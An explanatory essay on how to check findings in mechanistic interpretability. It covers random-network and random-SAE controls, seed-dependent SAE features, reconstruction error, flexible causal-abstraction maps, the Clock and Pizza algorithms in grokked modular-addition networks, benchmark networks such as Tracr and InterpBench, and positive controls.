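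For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features, based on text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model, and an earlier study of one-layer networks had also found a clear difference.

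In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell to near chance, which shows that the scoring was not simply too generous.

Random networks score highly because a feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is very easy to describe, and a network needs no training to produce it as long as "Paris" always enters in the same form. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random networks, features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens at every layer. The usual score did not reflect this difference because it measured how predictable a feature was, regardless of its complexity.

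### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a dictionary of 73,728 features.

In the "frozen decoder" version, the feature directions stayed random and only the encoder learned. In the "frozen encoder" version, random weights determined which activations excited each feature, while the SAE learned the thresholds and directions. The "soft-frozen decoder" started with random directions that could change during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These are the main comparisons:

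| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from its best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen decoder reproduced 0.79 of the variation, but it had plenty of room to learn, so this result doesn't show that training the feature directions achieves almost nothing. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the best of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.1.

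The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse. They reproduced only 0.58 and 0.60 of the variation, and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. Learned features therefore help to some extent on these two tests. But the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts, with an accuracy of 0.70 at one setting.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute that match to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will separate, for example, sports news from business news by chance. These matches resemble the salmon's false positives, but testing on new articles will not rule them out, because the directions do separate the two kinds of article, even though neither the network nor the SAE selected them for that purpose.

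Another experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, although some designs can find them under favourable conditions.

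### Features that depend on the random seed

If an SAE discovers features that belong to the network, one might expect a second SAE to find the same ones. An SAE's training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds.

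"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random seed. It matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Only 42% of the features were shared. In larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features were easy to describe, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another SAE.

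The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the type of SAE and the size of the dictionary explain much of the difference between that result and theirs. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features, were less stable than an older type that penalises the total activity. Larger dictionaries also reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it.

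Features that don't reappear in another SAE may still be meaningful. Suppose the activations contain a three-dimensional region, and one SAE describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The directions in each set are at right angles to one another and together cover the whole region. But the highest cosine similarity between directions from different sets is 0.67, so none of the features would count as shared.

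Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation when they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time, but most features reappeared in either nearly all the SAEs or almost none. The unstable features tended to occupy a lower-dimensional subspace than the stable ones did, and SAEs with different seeds found much the same subspace for them. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures because the model and dictionary size were different and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

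The unstable features were also active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable features) and more often responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, taking out four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

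A researcher who treats an unstable feature as a component of the network is therefore probably reporting an artefact, but a claim about the region it belongs to may be sound. Stability does not prove that a feature belongs to the network either, because all 96 SAEs used the same method and could share an error, just as one fixative could produce mesosomes in many cultures.

### The damage done by a reconstruction

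An SAE's reconstruction always differs somewhat from the original activation. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the fully trained SAE missed 15% of the variation. Variation is measured in squared distance, and the square root of 0.15 is about 0.39, so the typical error was about 39% as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

Researchers can measure how much this matters by replacing the network's original activations with the reconstruction and recording the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Heap and colleagues describe the usual score, which divides the resulting increase in loss by the increase from replacing the activations with zeros.

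Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by only 4% as much as zeros do (0.2/5.0), so researchers might say that the SAE recovers 96% of the loss. But a rise of 0.2 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen by 18%, which is a noticeable loss of ability. Zeros can also be an unusually harmful replacement, as Li and Janson found with single components, and this inflates the percentage. If a better replacement raised the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE would recover 90%.

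Random networks are no use as a control here because they already predict text so badly that replacing their original activations with the reconstruction makes little difference. An SAE with random parts, attached to a trained network, is a more useful comparison.

The reconstruction error can also spoil experiments on single features. Suppose a researcher switches off a feature in the SAE, inserts the edited reconstruction and sees the output change. Some of the change may come from the 15% of the variation that the SAE missed. The researcher can avoid this by changing the original activation only along the feature's direction *d*, as in patching. To reduce the feature's strength from 3 to 0, the researcher subtracts 3*d* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reproduce. The new state can still be off-distribution, and the result still depends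 on whether the SAE found the right direction.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A flexible tool can also find a whole algorithm in a network that doesn't have one, which is why DAS uses a fairly simple map, usually a rotation. The underlying theory doesn't require this restriction, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens without it.

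There is a proof that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map will match the two perfectly. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different internal states, and that for every possible output, some state makes the later layers produce it. A very flexible map could exploit these conditions by working like a lookup table that links each state to the input that produced it and to the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When the researcher changed a variable, the table could supply a state that made the later layers give the required answer, so the algorithm would be in the table rather than in the network.

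Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice. With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the indirect object identification task on 100% of interventions, although they could not perform the task. The smallest trained Pythia models could not perform it either, but they too could be matched to the algorithm with flexible maps. As training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. The accuracy of the most flexible map alone would not have shown this effect of training.

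Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, avoids this result but assumes that networks represent concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. The assumption is therefore reasonable for language models, but it could make researchers miss a non-linear representation. Using linear maps is not a complete safeguard either, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a random MLP with an ordinary linear search. A fair test would use equally flexible maps on trained and random networks and compare the results.

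### What a random network preserves

The main objection to these controls is that a random network can preserve much of its input's structure, even though it transforms that input randomly. A result found in a random network may therefore reflect structure in the text, although the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues show how this could work for SAEs. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *D* holds the directions of many features and *z* lists their strengths, with only a few features active. A layer with random weights *W* turns this into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same strengths, so an SAE could still find them. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found that the structure could survive them.

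The control with inconsistent embeddings supports this explanation, since the scores collapsed when the same word no longer entered the network in the same form each time. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier chess work in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess ideas, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not correspond to rare, separate elements of the input as many ideas in language do. If so, a random network would have less useful structure to pass on.

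However, some of the artificial examples suggested that random networks can also *create* sparse structure. Heap and colleagues do not know which effect matters more in language models. If a random network created the structure, the objection would fail, because the finding would reflect the network's design rather than the text.

When the structure does come from the input, the objection holds for claims about what information the activations contain. If a probe can identify a review's sentiment from a random network's activations, and control tasks show that it isn't just memorising words, then the activations contain that information. That may be all a researcher needs to know to build a sentiment detector. An SAE can also describe the activations accurately, however they arose.

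Despite this objection, the comparison with random networks still casts doubt on the claim that the network *learned* to represent sentiment. Which part of the learning a researcher can test also depends on which parts of the network are randomised. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest of the network. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the random layers still explained 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones early in the network, but by the end the difference was far larger than chance could explain. Most of the geographic information that a probe finds in an early layer therefore comes from the training of the embeddings, not of that layer.

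Claims about what a network *uses* need different evidence, because a trained network can rely on information that a random one would also preserve. In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 has to copy a name from earlier in the sentence. A random network could also carry a recognisable trace of that name, since each name always enters in the same form. A probe for the name might therefore do no better on GPT-2 than on the random network, even though GPT-2 has to use the name to answer correctly.

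## How can a finding be confirmed from undisturbed activity or from networks of known structure?

A finding from ablation or patching is much more convincing if it also fits evidence gathered without interference. That evidence can come from the network's weights, which are the same whether or not anyone experiments on it, and from its activations on ordinary inputs, which record its normal processing. Researchers can also test the method itself on a network whose mechanism they already know, much as Fischer tested fixatives on peptone.

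Weights and recordings can mislead too, because a network may contain structure that has no effect on its output. A researcher can test an explanation by using it to predict which new inputs the network will get wrong. If the prediction is correct, the explanation probably captures something that affects the network's behaviour.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, combined unusually detailed evidence from weights, activations and ablations. They trained a transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 20 gave 7. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It soon memorised the training data, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but took about 10,000 passes through that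 data to start getting the other pairs right, a delayed improvement called grokking.

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues identified, later nicknamed the Clock, treats each number as an angle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and MLP combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For example, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
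3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* a logit proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose the wrong one. The network adds the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five were equally strong, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

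The weights gave the first evidence for this algorithm. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding. The small number matters because a sum of waves can reproduce any list of 113 numbers, so finding waves in the weights proves nothing by itself. Waves at five of the six frequencies also reproduced the weights leading from the MLP neurons to the logits, with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Later parts of the network made little use of the sixth frequency, so a researcher who looked only at the embedding would have overestimated its importance.

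The activations matched the expected structure. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. The output weights use ten directions in the MLP, two for each frequency, and the sine or cosine of the summed angle explained 93–98% of the variation in activity along them. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. This formula has only five adjustable numbers and the network produces over 1.4 million logits, so overfitting cannot plausibly explain the fit.

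Nanda and colleagues then removed each frequency from the logits in turn. Removing any of the five raised the loss substantially, while removing all the others reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP halved the loss. Removing those directions raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

These ablations are easier to interpret than most because, after the MLP, this network only computes weighted sums. Removing a component therefore subtracts exactly what it contributed, and no later layer can compensate or react to an off-distribution state.

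The agreement is evidence because the three kinds of data have different weaknesses. The weights might contain unused structure, the activations might be by-products, and an ablation might cause general damage, but these errors would be unlikely to pick out the same five frequencies. If a faulty analysis chose five of the 56 frequencies at random, it would match another analysis about once in 3.8 million attempts. All the analyses used the same mathematics of waves, which could bias each of them towards finding waves but would not explain why they found the same five frequencies.

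The explanation also showed when the network learned the algorithm. In versions of the network from about 1,400 training passes onward, removing the five frequencies harmed performance on the training pairs. Performance on new pairs suddenly improved about 8,000 passes later, so the algorithm had been developing while the network still seemed only to memorise.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case in networks trained with many wrong labels. The researchers read the positions of the waves from the weights and used them to build idealised networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, while the trained networks reached only 0.40%. The weights therefore held useful structure that hardly affected the trained networks' accuracy. Some of the improvement may have come from the idealisation, since replacing messy weights with clean waves adds information about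 how the task should be solved.

### Clock or Pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition that wraps around at 59, and found evidence of an algorithm other than the Clock. In some of these networks, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, so it could not help with multiplication as it normally does in the Clock.

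The alternative, called the Pizza, uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8, the first two on the side towards 2 and the third on the side towards 8. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 12 and 6 or 1 and 7, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum.

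The two algorithms predict different logits:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

In the Pizza algorithm, the logit for the right answer should fall as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ordinary inputs with a score that is near 0 if the distance between the numbers explains the logit and near 1 if the distance is irrelevant. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and the one with normal attention scored 0.85.

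They had seen this pattern before they worked out the Pizza algorithm, so it was not a fresh prediction. A stricter test was to keep only one of the circles in the embedding, which should make the network fail on opposite pairs. The fixed-attention network's accuracy did fall to zero at particular distances between the numbers, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

The fit to the logits also shows why an explanation should be compared with an alternative. With one circle isolated, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the logits of the network with fixed attention. That might have seemed a reasonably good fit if nobody had known that the Pizza formula explained 99%.

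Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did. Finding an algorithm in one network is therefore weak evidence that another uses it, even if both always give the right answer.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a more general strategy. In this strategy, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates that are close together on its own circle, and the network combines these sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of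 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with simple waves in many networks without reducing accuracy. But different circuits can carry out the same strategy, so identifying the strategy does not show which circuit a network uses.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers. They examined the numbers entering the first layer of MLP neurons. These numbers should form a circle if attention had already added the angles, while averaging should produce a filled disc. They found nearly identical discs with normal and fixed attention, including in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both of those networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation for a given frequency. They conclude that the Clock,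 as Zhong and colleagues define it, does not arise naturally in such networks.

This is strong evidence that the two types of network begin in the same way, but not that they are identical throughout. Zhong and colleagues' score measures how the final logits depend on the inputs, and networks with the same disc in the first layer could still differ in that dependence. The evidence also does not conflict with Nanda and colleagues' main measurements, because the MLP could still produce the cosine of the summed angle from a disc. Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the five frequencies is therefore stronger than their evidence for how the network multiplies.

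Research from 2026 has not ended the disagreement. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms, while citing the attempt to unify them. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a few frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's strength in a transformer and about 75% in two MLPs, though it trained only one network of each type.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) varied the rule used to update the weights. Every rule that produced grokking led to the same wave-based computation rather than the Pizza algorithm, but the number of neurons involved varied greatly. With a standard rule, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of 154 of a layer's 256 neurons. Giving every neuron a learning signal of equal size raised this to 254 and reduced test accuracy by only about two percentage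 points. The network with the more evenly spread computation was also more robust to the random deletion of neurons. Someone who judged these networks by ablation alone might conclude that they used different algorithms, although they used the same one.

### Networks built to a plan

In trained networks, researchers have to infer the algorithm before they can judge whether a method found it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that avoids this problem by turning programs into transformer weights. The tool gives each of the program's variables its own directions in the residual stream. MLPs carry out operations on single tokens, and attention heads combine information from different tokens. For example, in the program that finds the share of tokens that are x's, an MLP marks each x and a head then averages the marks.

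*Tracr* compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at familiar shapes. A compiled network, whose structure is known, provides a familiar shape. But like Hacking's lettered grid, it tests a method only for the errors the method can make on that object.

*InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 networks that are closer to ordinary ones because they learned their weights in training. Each is modelled on a compiled network, whose components the researchers matched to heads and MLPs in the new network. During training, they swapped the state of a matched component between two inputs and penalised the new network unless its output changed as the compiled network's did. They also penalised it if swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output. Another network, with six layers and four heads per layer, learned a simplified version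 of the circuit for indirect object identification.

In both kinds of network, researchers can score a method by counting the true circuit connections it finds and the false ones it adds. They still have to decide what counts as part of the circuit, as Miller and colleagues found with a compiled network.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces a benchmark that covers four tasks and five models, with separate tracks for finding circuits and finding variables. Nobody knows the full mechanism of most ordinary language models, so the benchmark scores a method mainly by how well its findings predict the effects of interventions.

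For circuits, a method ranks the network's connections by importance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on MIB, explains that the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Suppose one method's ranking preserves 40%, 80% and 100% of the behaviour when the top 10%, 50% and 100% of connections are kept. A ranking that preserves 80%, 90% and 100% scores higher because the important connections are nearer the top. The best-performing methods in MIB were attribution methods, which usually estimate importance from gradients, and methods that learn which connections to keep. In the competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also helped.

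To locate a variable, a method has to find where the network represents a concept, and it is scored on whether changing the concept there alters the output as predicted. DAS performed best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. This is useful evidence against the autoencoders, but DAS had an advantage because its training objective is much the same as what the benchmark scores. The experiments with planted pathways showed that DAS can meet that objective through the wrong mechanism.

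Non-linear methods then improved on earlier results in the competition. Flexible maps can match even random networks to an algorithm, so these gains are harder to interpret without running the same test on them.

### Are built networks too clean?

A method might succeed on a compiled network only because the network is tidy. Ordinary networks often seem to use overlapping directions for different features, and training does not favor keeping their parts separate. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from compiled weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same job as the originals. The researchers attribute this success to the simple form of the weights, which an ordinary language model is unlikely to have.

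Liu and Chen provide some direct evidence that the tidiness of the test network matters. They tested a method that Grant and colleagues had proposed for detecting harmful divergence. It isolates the unnatural part of a patched state, adds it to ordinary states and measures how much the output changes. Among successful interventions in a small artificial network, the method had an AUROC of 0.87. With similar silent units planted in GPT-2, it scored 0.87 on the agreement task but only 0.65 on the gender task. In one of the harder cases, where the planted pathway kept every neuron within its natural range, it scored 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

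If a method cannot find a circuit that occupies its own directions in a clean network, there is little reason to trust it where circuits overlap. Success is weaker evidence, but it justifies trying the method on a harder case.

InterpBench answers part of the objection by using trained weights. But its networks, unlike ordinary ones, are trained to respond correctly to swapped states, so a method that relies on swaps could do better on InterpBench than on a typical model. Planting a known structure in a pretrained model avoids this problem and leaves the rest of the network messy, though researchers then know the truth only about the part they planted.

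Testing a method requires more than one kind of network. Compiled networks are best for finding basic errors, because there is little doubt about the right answer. Trained and modified networks are better for testing whether the method still works under more realistic conditions.

### When finding nothing means something

Known structures also help researchers interpret negative results. If a test finds no sign of a structure, researchers need to know that it would probably have found the structure if it were there. They can check this with a positive control, by applying the same test to a case where they know the structure is present.

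Suppose a researcher searches a network for a backup circuit and finds none. To test the search, the researcher plants a backup circuit in each of 20 copies of the network and searches again. If the search finds only two of them, the original result is very weak evidence that the network has no backup circuit. Finding all 20 would make that evidence much stronger, but it wouldn't show that the search never fails, because a method that misses 14% of such circuits would still find all 20 about one time in 20.

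The control also has to resemble the structure researchers worry about missing. Freeze-fracture readily showed mesosomes in chemically fixed cells, which gave Higgins and Daneo-Moore something like a positive control. But they suspected that the fixative changed how the membranes broke. If so, success in fixed cells would not show that the technique worked in unfixed ones. Likewise, a method that finds a strong planted circuit may still miss a weak one spread across many neurons.

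Researchers also need to know how often a test gives false positives. They can measure this on a random network or along a direction they know to be irrelevant. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor allowed checks for both false positives and false negatives, because engineers already knew its structure.

### Checking a claim about grammatical number

Suppose a researcher finds that pushing a language model's state along a certain direction makes it continue "The key" with "are" instead of "is". The researcher claims that this direction carries grammatical number, meaning that the model represents singular and plural along it and uses the representation to choose verbs. The following checks could all go against the claim:

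1. **Natural activity.** The researcher records the value along the direction in new sentence pairs that differ only in number. It would count against the claim if singular and plural values overlapped almost completely. It would also be a bad sign if "bus" scored as plural and "children" as singular, because the direction might then respond to a final *s*.

2. **Prediction.** Language models sometimes choose the wrong verb when another noun intervenes, as in "The key to the cabinets". Before looking at the model's answers, the researcher uses the value just before the verb to forecast which sentences will cause mistakes. If mistakes are no more common when the value is on the wrong side, the model probably doesn't rely on this direction in such sentences.

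3. **Weights.** The researcher looks for later heads and neurons that read the direction and favour one verb form over the other. If none of them reads it, and it does not affect the final logits directly, the model cannot use it to choose the verb. Finding such a connection is weaker evidence, because the neurons involved might never be active on ordinary sentences.

4. **Random controls.** The researcher repeats the search on networks with random weights, and on the trained network with the singular and plural labels shuffled. If shuffled labels yield directions that separate new sentences just as well, the method is at fault. An equally good result in random networks would undermine the claim that training produced the representation, though the trained model might still use it.

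5. **A change within the natural range.** The researcher swaps the direction's value between matched singular and plural sentences. It counts against the claim if the verb changes only when the push is far larger than any natural difference, or if the effect disappears when later neurons are held within their usual ranges. If the swap also changes the tense or the subject of the text, the direction carries more than number.

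6. **Another method.** The researcher looks for the direction again using different sentences and a method with different likely errors. If the new direction is nearly at right angles to the old one, the claim that number has a single direction is in trouble. Both might still belong to a larger region that carries number, which the researcher could test by swapping the whole region.

7. **Positive control.** The researcher runs the same checks on a network trained to store number along a known direction. If they reject that direction, a failure in the original model says little about the claim. If they accept an irrelevant direction instead, passing them is no longer good evidence.
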